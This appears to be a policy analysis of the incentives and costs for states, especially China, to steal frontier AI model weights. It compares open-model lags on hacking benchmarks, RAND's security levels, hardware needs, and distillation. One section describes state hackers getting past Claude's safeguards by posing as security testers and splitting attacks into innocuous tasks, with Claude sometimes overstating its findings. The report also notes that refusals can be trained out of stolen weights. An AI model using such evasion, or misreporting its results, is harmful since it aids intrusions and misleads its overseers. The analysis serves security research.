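Forecasts of the lag have a poor record. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on that date. The title was partly a joke. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on a related index.

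### Hacking

The lag in hacking matters most for several of the attackers considered here, and government institutes have studied it more closely than the other lags. AISI's short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws in websites and taking programs apart to see how they work. They range from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty.

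The simulated network attack, called The Last Ones, is a much longer task, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, so its overall result only matched that of the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it fails to follow a long plan.

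AISI's overall estimate of the lag, four to seven months, was shorter than the six to ten it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. Price also narrows the gap a little. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, so an attacker with a fixed budget could give the open model more than twice as many attempts.

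CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It judged the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability, whereas comparing AISI's range with Epoch AI's average might suggest the opposite.

The next version, GLM-5.3, seems to have lagged more. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* named it as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026. Z.ai had claimed in August that it rivalled the top American models. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so it is hard to say whether the gap has widened since July.

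A seven-month lag in mid-October would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of mid-March, just before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jumps in hacking ability. A six-month lag would put it level with those of mid-April, when Mythos Preview was already in use. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with the first of those jumps. AISI had warned in July that its own results could not be used to predict when open models would do so.

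Open-weight models also trailed closed ones by about seven months on a task unrelated to hacking, Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

### Where a small gap is decisive

Open models' average lag behind closed ones is a poor guide when the attacker's task requires a minimum level of capability. Kimi K3, the clearest example, came closer to the frontier by general measures than most open models before it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between the best open and closed models on Epoch AI's index at five points on 1 September, when K3 was the leading open model.

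In July, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested K3's hacking ability and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of most web pages. The model had to turn each flaw into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer, and it earned partial credit for progress towards one.

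Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By these scores, K3 was a little under half as good. But attackers usually want to run any code they like on the target machine, and K3 achieved that for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models averaged 20.

A skilled hacker might finish K3's partial exploits, so they have some value to a capable intelligence service, but much less to someone who depends on the model for the whole job. K3's failure on all 41 tasks doesn't prove that it could never succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 7 percent would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

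In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

How much that difference is worth depends on what a failure costs the attacker. With a one-in-ten chance each time, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. If failures cost nothing, an attacker could simply keep running K3 and would have little reason to steal anything better for this purpose. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the attacker gets one try, and a model that succeeds seven times in ten is worth far more. (Ten attempts are too few to pin down K3's success rate, which could plausibly be under 1 percent or over 40.)

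UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. K3 was already capable enough for an attacker content with such targets. The stolen model's advantage would mostly be against better defended targets, but the institutes' simulation can't measure that advantage because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

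The length of a task can act as a threshold too. The research group METR measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

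Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours, so by that ratio an open model of the same date could manage tasks of about seven hours. Either would probably be good enough for work that takes an afternoon. A thief gains most on tasks between those lengths, where the open model usually fails and the stolen one has a reasonable chance.

Open models eventually cross these thresholds, sometimes soon after another open model has failed a test. In October, three months after K3 scored zero, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for the Firefox browser in a test by Epoch AI, although it could work from published security fixes.

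### Three frontiers

"The frontier" can mean at least three different things, and a thief isn't necessarily interested in the one that most published lags use.

*Public closed models*, such as Claude Fable 5.2, are those anyone can pay to use. Their providers' filters may make the public version of a leading model less useful to someone with harmful aims than a weaker open model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. AISI points out that anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

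Only customers the provider has approved can use *restricted versions*. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 alongside Fable 5.2, and described them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Since the filters on Anthropic's servers aren't part of the weights, a thief who copied Fable would have something close to Mythos.

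*Unreleased models* exist only inside the companies that made them. A company may still be testing them, or it may have decided to keep them for its own use.

Most published estimates of the lag compare open models with public closed ones, so they understate the distance to the other two kinds. CAISI's July results give some idea of how far ahead a restricted model can be. On the browser exploit test, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and GPT-5.5, the better of the two public closed models in the comparison, scored 41. The restricted Claude Mythos Preview scored 57, so GLM-5.2 trailed it by nearly twice as much as it trailed GPT-5.5. On a set of hacking puzzles, however, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview.

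CAISI switched off the filters that normally surround the closed models to measure their full ability. The joint test of K3 did the same. This makes the institutes' figures more useful for judging a theft than a general index, which often scores a model as customers receive it. Mozilla notes that the Artificial Analysis scores for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol include "fallbacks", which presumably means that another model answers when a safeguard blocks the main one. If so, the scores may understate the main model's ability and make open models look closer than they are.

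Nobody outside the companies can measure the lag behind unreleased models. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached a given score earlier with a private model, and Epoch AI adds that leading labs don't always release their most capable models. The lag behind a company's internal frontier is the published lag plus the time the company had an equally good model before releasing one. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working two months before it went on sale, K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release would have been about four months when measured against what a thief inside Anthropic could have taken.

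### Cutting dangerous skills before release

Open models might also fall further behind on dangerous tasks because their developers deliberately limit them. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these precautions.

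The model's failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, while Moonshot says it kept its general coding skills. An index of general ability would miss most of this difference, so an attacker who chose K3.1 Pro because it topped the open-weight rankings might find it worse at hacking than expected. The filtering also differs from training a model to refuse, which blocks an ability the model still has. If a model never learned a skill, removing its refusals would not give it that skill. Whoever holds the weights could try to teach it the missing skills, but would need suitable data and some expertise.

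The filtering had a modest effect, however. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model scored 33 percent on the same test. Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor, and the filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Moonshot's stated aim was also limited to not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which would still allow an open model to come close to that frontier.

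No outside test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability appears to have come out by early December, so its lag behind closed models at hacking is unknown. Filtering by one company can't lengthen open models' lag much if another company publishes an equally capable model without filtering. An attacker who found K3.1 Pro inadequate could use Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking as of October.

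## What it takes to steal and run a frontier model

A thief needs resources both to get the weights and to run the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study quoted earlier, is the usual reference for what getting the weights takes. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity according to the people, time and money behind them. Later assessments of AI companies' security use the same scale.

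### RAND's five levels

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Methods likely to work, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 | hobbyists | 0 |
| OC2 | one capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | individual professional hackers | 2 |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | $1 million | crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 13 |
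| OC4 | 100 specialists | a year | $10 million | many national intelligence agencies | 18 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | years | $1 billion | the most capable states, for their top priorities | 29 |

The levels describe operations rather than organisations. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only their few highest priorities. A state that wants a model's weights therefore has to decide whether stealing them is important enough to be one of those few. Operations at the top two levels have advantages that money can't quickly buy, such as legal cover, the ability to intercept communications and, at OC5, access that took decades to build.

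OC3 combines two different kinds of attacker, crime syndicates and insiders. A disgruntled employee may have no budget and little hacking skill, but starts out inside the company. RAND grouped the two because defending against either requires about the same investment.

The budgets probably overstate what one more theft would cost a state. RAND points out that a state with existing tools and staff pays far less for an extra operation than it paid to build that capacity. But if the victim discovers a secret software flaw that the state was using, the state may no longer be able to use it in any other operation.

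### What the success estimates measure

At each level, RAND's experts scored 38 attack methods from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The last column of the table counts the methods with at least a 60 percent chance of success. The count rises by 11 from OC2 to OC3 and by 11 from OC4 to OC5.

The experts counted an attempt as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A theft usually takes several such steps, so their scores are not the odds of stealing a model. If a theft takes four steps and each has a 70 percent chance, all four will work 24 percent of the time, or 66 percent of the time if each has a 90 percent chance. The experts also had in mind an ordinary technology company with basic defences, and a leading AI company should be harder to enter. But an attacker whose first method fails can try another, and blocking one kind of attack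 does little to block the rest. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing levels than for estimating *p*, the chance that a theft succeeds.

The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Some thought the defences RAND recommends against OC3 attackers would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could ever do much to hinder an OC5 operation. Depending on who is right, a state's chance of success could be low or close to certain.

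### How secure the labs are now

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop most attackers at the matching level of capacity. RAND (2024) concluded that no company could yet reach SL5, which would require keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when the model was in use. Reaching it would probably also require help from national security agencies.

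The leading companies now seem to be at about level 3. A *Financial Times* report of 4 December cited two unnamed people who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level (relayed by Faisal, 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate for frontier AI companies.

Faisal takes this to mean that the companies can keep out crime syndicates but not government hackers. It is only safe to assume that a company can keep out syndicates if it has fully reached level 3. RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders, so a company just below level 3 might still lose its weights to a determined employee or a highly capable criminal group.

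Anthropic's own commitments also stop at about this point. Its ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without choosing a target, but not a state that targets Anthropic in particular. Some other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

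The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) specifies protections against OC5 operations, but companies still have to build them. In July, *AI Security Priorities* described defending weights against top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

If the labs are at level 3, a state may not need an OC5 operation to steal their weights. In the earlier example, where a stolen model was worth an extra $2 billion a year, a four-month lead is worth $667 million. Ignoring retaliation, a $10 million operation would break even with a 1.5 percent chance of success. An OC5 operation that used its full $1 billion budget would lose money even if it were certain to succeed.

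Time may be a bigger problem than money. RAND's OC4 operation takes about a year, and open models usually catch up sooner. A state that spent a year getting to a chosen model could find that an equally good one had become available for free. It would do better to get into the company, stay there, and take whatever model was newest when it was ready. This is realistic for a capable intelligence service because, according to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

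The large size of the weights file is one of the defenders' few natural advantages. If a company's hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying a file as large as Kimi K3's would take 17 days, giving the company time to notice. RAND includes such limits in level 4, though its experts argued about whether they work and how much they would interfere with legitimate use.

Research secrets have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A good training method also improves every later model. A state with its own chips and researchers might therefore find a company's methods easier to steal and more useful than its weights. An attacker who can't train models has much less use for those methods.

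### Fitting the model into memory

The amount of memory a stolen model needs depends on the number of parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights, and on how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

**memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8**

Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists their format as MXFP4, which stores each number in 4 bits and adds a scaling factor for every 32 numbers. The parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, and the scaling factors bring the total to about 1.5 terabytes, the size of the file Moonshot published.

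A typical AI server has eight chips. If each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, the server has about 1.13 terabytes, which is too little for K3. Two of these servers can hold the 4-bit version, and an 8-bit version would need three. Some newer chips have 288 gigabytes, and one server with eight of those could hold the 4-bit version. The servers also need some spare memory for the text the model is processing.

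Other open models need far less hardware. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

K3 needs all that memory even though it uses only 104 billion parameters, less than 4 percent of the total, for each small piece of text. The next piece may use different parameters, so the server has to keep all of them in memory. This design greatly reduces computation, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to start running the model.

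Most leading closed models' developers don't publish the models' sizes, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how many servers those models need. A thief might not know until after stealing the file. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4 took up terabytes.

If the model were too big for the thief's hardware, the thief could round its weights to fewer bits and accept some loss of quality. K3 probably loses little at 4 bits because, as NVIDIA notes, Moonshot prepared it for that format during the later stages of training. A model without that preparation might lose more, and the thief would give up some of the extra ability that made the theft worthwhile.

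### One copy or thousands

How much hardware a thief needs beyond the minimum depends mostly on its aim. The numbers here are only orders of magnitude.

| Aim | Copies the thief must run |
|---|---|
| Sell the file, publish it or demand a ransom | none, though a buyer may want to see it work |
| Get expert advice, or attack one network | one |
| Search a lot of software for flaws, or sift intercepted messages | tens or hundreds |
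| Sell access to the public, or automate AI research | thousands |

A medium-sized company can afford two servers, so the cost of hardware for one copy won't stop a state and probably won't stop a rich criminal group. One copy can also handle many requests at once. Suppose a copy of a K3-sized model can run 100 agents, each working on its own task. Running 10,000 agents would then take 100 copies, or 200 servers with 1,600 chips.

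In 2024, RAND treated the cost of running a stolen model as a minor obstacle, estimating it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token averages about three quarters of a word). That estimate is reasonable for a provider with busy servers, but a thief who buys two servers and uses them for an hour a day also pays for the 23 hours they sit idle. Agents on long tasks also use far more tokens than someone asking a chatbot for advice.

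The most valuable uses of a stolen model tend to need the most hardware. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mainly considers a company close to fully automating its AI research, when a model may be worth more for its work inside the company than for sale to customers. A thief who wanted such a model for the same purpose would need to run thousands of copies, and would need more chips for the experiments those copies proposed. A state short of chips, such as China, would have to take them from its own researchers or companies. Breaking into a few important networks takes much less hardware, so a state could get a good deal of value from a stolen model without a large data centre.

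### Engineers, software and secrecy

To run a stolen model, a thief needs to know its architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, as well as having its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are therefore slightly optimistic in agreeing with Mahmood that a thief can use stolen weights at once. RAND was less sure than Banerjee that the weights reveal the architecture, but thought companies find the architecture harder to protect than the weights anyway, because it is small and many employees need to know it.

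Engineers then have to write or adapt software that spreads the model over many chips and answers requests at a useful speed. For hacking or programming, they also need tools that let the model run commands, read the results and try again. A closed model owes some of its performance to this surrounding software, so a thief who took only the weights might at first get worse results than the company's customers. A state with good engineers could solve these problems, but the stolen model's lead over open-weight models may last only a few months, and this work would use up some of that time.

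People who use K3 can get others to do much of this work. Northflank, a cloud company, offers to help customers choose the hardware and set the model up. Customers can also pay someone else to host it. An attacker who wants more privacy can rent bare servers and run K3 there without arousing much suspicion, because many legitimate businesses do the same.

A thief has to keep the stolen model secret. Renting servers means putting the file on another company's machines, where US rules on the remote use of chips may apply. Each engineer who works on the model, and each official who uses it, is another person who might talk. Intelligence services are used to keeping secrets in small groups, but a model that only a small group may use is worth less than one available to a whole government. Secrecy therefore makes a stolen model less valuable as well as more expensive, and it is hardest to maintain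 when the thief's aims require thousands of copies.

A stolen model also gets no updates, whereas anyone who downloaded K3 in July 2026 could switch to K3.1 Pro for free in November. The thief can train its copy further, or steal the next version if it still has access, but each new attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

As a stolen model ages, it also becomes expensive to run compared with newer models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on several kinds of benchmark had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, matching the stolen model's performance would cost about half as much after four months. Some of the fall comes from better hardware, which a thief can buy like anyone else. Part of the rest comes from more efficient models, which don't make the stolen one any cheaper to run.

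### Cheap hardware

An attacker that can't run a stolen frontier model usually can't run the largest open models either, but it can download a smaller one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that open models small enough to run on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The card cost less than $2,500, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the finding.

Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may have been somewhat longer. The measurement is also 16 months old, and Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a newer one, so it doesn't show how far behind the models that fit on a gaming card are today. The best open models are now far too large for one card. K3's weights alone would fill 47 RTX 5090s, which have 32 gigabytes of memory each.

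A stolen frontier model is almost worthless to someone with a single card, except to sell or publish. A free model that fits on the card is much more useful, even if it is a year behind. For an attacker with a few servers, theft requires no more hardware than a download, because K3 and a stolen model of the same size need the same machines. But the thief also has to break in, make up for the missing software and stay hidden.

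## States with strong AI labs: China

China could probably mount an operation at the top level of RAND's scale, but it also has some of the best substitutes for any model weights it might steal. Its companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and its government can probably get those companies' unpublished models.

### The model China would otherwise use

To China, a stolen American model is worth only what it adds to the newest working model inside any Chinese lab. Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how far their internal models are ahead of their published ones. scaling01 (2026) argued in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that American labs test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese labs, which could add a month to the gap between them. If so, Chinese labs publish sooner after finishing a model, and their unpublished models are not as far ahead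 of their published ones as American labs' are. In July 2026, scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty about releasing them.

Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of the lead a thief could get. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. scaling01 extended the trends in Moonshot's and Z.ai's scores on Epoch AI's index and estimated that each company would match Mythos Preview a little under nine months after the announcement, with a plausible range of about six and a half to more than twelve months. On that estimate, a spy who copied the model in February would have been about ten months ahead of published Chinese models. If Chinese labs have models working a month before they publish them, the lead over the best Chinese models would have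 been about nine months.

That may be too long. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, only seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it matched the newer Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. But scaling01 considers that index a measure of everyday usefulness, so K3.1 Pro may still have trailed Mythos Preview on harder tasks.

In the earlier example, a hypothetical state had a 30 percent chance of success and spent $100 million on the theft. With a nine-month lead, that state breaks even if the stolen model is worth about $444 million a year more to it than its own best model. China would struggle to get that much extra value from ordinary programming or translation, because its companies can also buy access to American models through resellers. It might get that much from using the model for AI research, hacking, or training other models.

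### Speeding up AI research

Suppose a stolen model makes China's AI researchers 1.5 times as productive, and they use it for six months before a Chinese model matches it. If the researchers' own work is the only limit on progress, they do nine months' work in those six months, and they keep the three-month gain after the stolen model is out of date.

Researchers also have to wait for experiments, which need chips. If experiments take up a share *w* of research time and the model speeds up only the rest, the overall speed-up is

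**S = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / 1.5)**

If experiments take up half of research time, research goes 1.2 times as fast, and six months of work yields an extra 1.2 months of progress. If they take up four fifths, the gain is about 13 days. The gain from theft is smaller still if a Chinese model could have done some of the same work. The last column of the table assumes that such a model makes researchers 1.3 times as productive.

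| Share of research time spent on experiments | Extra months, compared with no model | Extra months, compared with the domestic model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Half | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Four fifths | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Running the stolen model also takes chips. If it took a tenth of the chips that researchers used for experiments, and experiments took up four fifths of their time, research would go about 2 percent slower than with no model.

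A 1.5-fold gain in productivity is plausible for some kinds of work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. Suppose a researcher hands over a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and redoes the task if the agent failed. At a 46 percent success rate, the researcher spends an average of about 2.1 hours per task, a 1.4-fold speed-up. At 23 percent, the average saving is only about 11 minutes.

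The success rate depends heavily on the task. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They also use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the median rate, a thousand Chinese researchers would use $2.4 million worth a day, and China would have to supply the chips.

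Google DeepMind's experience suggests a smaller effect. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says the company reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October report probably deserves more weight than an interview remark because it rested on measurements, but it may already have been becoming outdated.

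Some evidence also suggests that models can reduce the need for chips. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran them. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 experts. If a model shortened experiments by that factor and made the rest of the work 1.5 times as fast, a lab that had spent half its time on experiments would do almost eleven months of work in six. Eight tasks are weak evidence for such a forecast, but more efficient experiments would be especially useful to a lab short of chips.

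But Opus 5.5 is on public sale, and Chinese labs already use American hosted models for research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study new model architectures, and how SenseTime used it to start and monitor training runs. Both companies took a risk, since Anthropic could see what they were working on.

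A thief would gain more from a model that no reseller offered yet. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 judged almost as capable as Mythos Preview, went on general sale about 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a 15-week head start would mean more than twice the efficiency.

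### Hacking skills that providers restrict

Hosted access and distillation are poorer substitutes for stealing weights when the goal is hacking skills, because American companies guard those more closely than their models' general skills. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to distil hacking skills from Fable. Anthropic reported that its safeguards spoiled the results and that Z.ai eventually gave up. The researchers switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Someone who stole either model's weights could train away its refusals and would have no account for Anthropic to close.

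Z.ai still ended up with the best open-weight model for hacking as of October. Anthropic also found in experiments that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about them. Safeguards on one subject may therefore delay a determined company by only a few months.

The value of those months to a state depends on what its hackers can already do. Kimi K3 built no complete browser exploits in its July test, but skilled hackers could finish some of its partial ones. China has many such hackers, so it loses less by using the weaker model than a country without them would.

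Even ordinary hosted models have helped Chinese-speaking hackers find security flaws at scale. Anthropic tracked a group, probably based in Changsha, that included two undergraduates and targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated projects used Claude to study network equipment and identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

A restricted model would presumably find more flaws, or better hidden ones. A spy service could use a stolen copy for a few months, save the flaws it found, and exploit them years later, when the model itself was out of date. The formula for net gain counts a stolen model's yearly value only until a free model catches up, so it may understate what a hacking model is worth to a patient state. However, companies with legitimate access to Mythos Preview can search the same software and fix the flaws they find, which would leave the thief with fewer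 to exploit.

### A state-sponsored group that used Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

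The hackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They broke each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while the hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes. The hackers had to check Claude's work because its output sometimes overstated what it had found or included passwords that didn't work.

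China had good models of its own by then, but the group may have chosen Claude because it was better. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones at hacking. The group also used Claude Code, which was ready to run commands and use other software, and Anthropic supplied the chips to run the model.

The case is weak evidence that the group did not have Claude's weights, because with them it could have run the model privately. Another part of the Chinese state could still have had the weights and kept them secret from the state's own hackers.

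Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. A group that ran DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models on its own machines would not appear in the company's records, so those records do not establish that Chinese state hackers generally prefer American models.

The group broke into some targets using a model hosted by Anthropic, which reduces the incentive to steal weights. But in the ten days after noticing the campaign, Anthropic traced and banned the group's accounts and warned victims. An operation against a more sensitive target could not accept that risk of exposure. It might use an open-weight model instead, so stolen weights would help mainly if the open model wasn't good enough.

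A Chinese agency that wants secrecy has to run the model itself, because it can't be sure of privacy on a Chinese company's servers either. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, believed that Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of someone in Chengdu, when Claude was doing it on an American company's account.

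### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A stolen model would be very useful for training a Chinese one. Claude now shows users only a summary of its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. One Chinese lab ran more than 12,000 test requests to find ways around Anthropic's protections, and most of them failed. Someone with the weights could read all of the model's reasoning and see the probability it gave to every possible next word. Training a second model on these probabilities is more effective than training it on the chosen word alone. scaling01 remarked that real distillation technically requires this kind of access.

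Chinese companies have done a great deal without stealing weights. In September 2026 NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than that it ordered them. They inferred distillation's importance from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but heavy use isn't a measure of how much ability the companies gained. Some details are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

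Alibaba ran the largest campaign that Anthropic has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in stricter enforcement, but it is in the best position to count requests to its own servers. If exchanges averaged 10 cents at official prices, the campaign would have cost about $15 million, or $1.5 million at the resellers' usual discount. RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for an operation by a typical national intelligence agency, and such an operation might well fail.

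Chips would not be much of an obstacle to distilling from stolen weights. If each exchange produced 3,000 tokens and one copy of the model could produce 5,000 tokens a second, a dozen copies could have matched Alibaba's average rate. With two servers per copy, this would take fewer than 200 chips, which Alibaba could surely spare. Hosted distillation is attractive mainly because it is already cheap and delivers much of the benefit.

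The Chinese state can also benefit from a distillation campaign it doesn't run. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces, and Just Security warned that capabilities copied from American models could reach military and intelligence systems this way. Stealing weights would still provide things that distilling a hosted model can't, mainly unreleased models and restricted capabilities.

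### Stealing methods instead

China might gain more from stealing an American lab's training methods than from stealing its weights, because a good method improves every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the idea before it was published would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

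Weights reveal few of the methods a company used to build its model. Beyond the architecture, a thief would want to know how the company chose its data, how it ordered the training, and which experiments failed. Documents and people are better sources for that information.

Methods are especially valuable to a country short of chips. RAND's researchers cited an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A lab six months behind on methods could therefore gain as much by catching up as by getting 68 percent more chips for training (2^(6/8) ≈ 1.68). In practice it would gain less, because no spy would get every method and some would not suit the lab's hardware.

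China is also one of the few countries with enough researchers, data and computing power to put a stolen method to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed to DeepSeek, whose models rivalled American ones on several benchmarks though they were trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A lab with that much skill could probably make good use of stolen methods.

Methods are also harder to protect than weights. They exist in code, documents and people's heads, and the experts RAND consulted thought even weak attackers had a good chance of getting them through human sources. A company can look for its weights on a rival's server, but it can seldom prove that the rival stole an idea rather than developing it independently. However, some methods lose their value within weeks as others discover them or find something better.

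The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, fits this pattern because the documents he took were about the infrastructure for training and running models. But one conviction is weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence wants most, especially since an employee who copies documents to a personal account is much easier to catch and convict than a foreign hacker who copies weights.

### What China would risk

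Stealing weights could damage China's relations with the United States and lead to sanctions or tighter limits on chip exports. If the state in the earlier example faced a 20 percent chance of exposure, and exposure would cost it $1 billion, its expected cost would rise from $100 million to $300 million. With a nine-month lead, the stolen model would have to be worth about $1.3 billion a year more than the best domestic one to justify the theft, three times the premium needed before.

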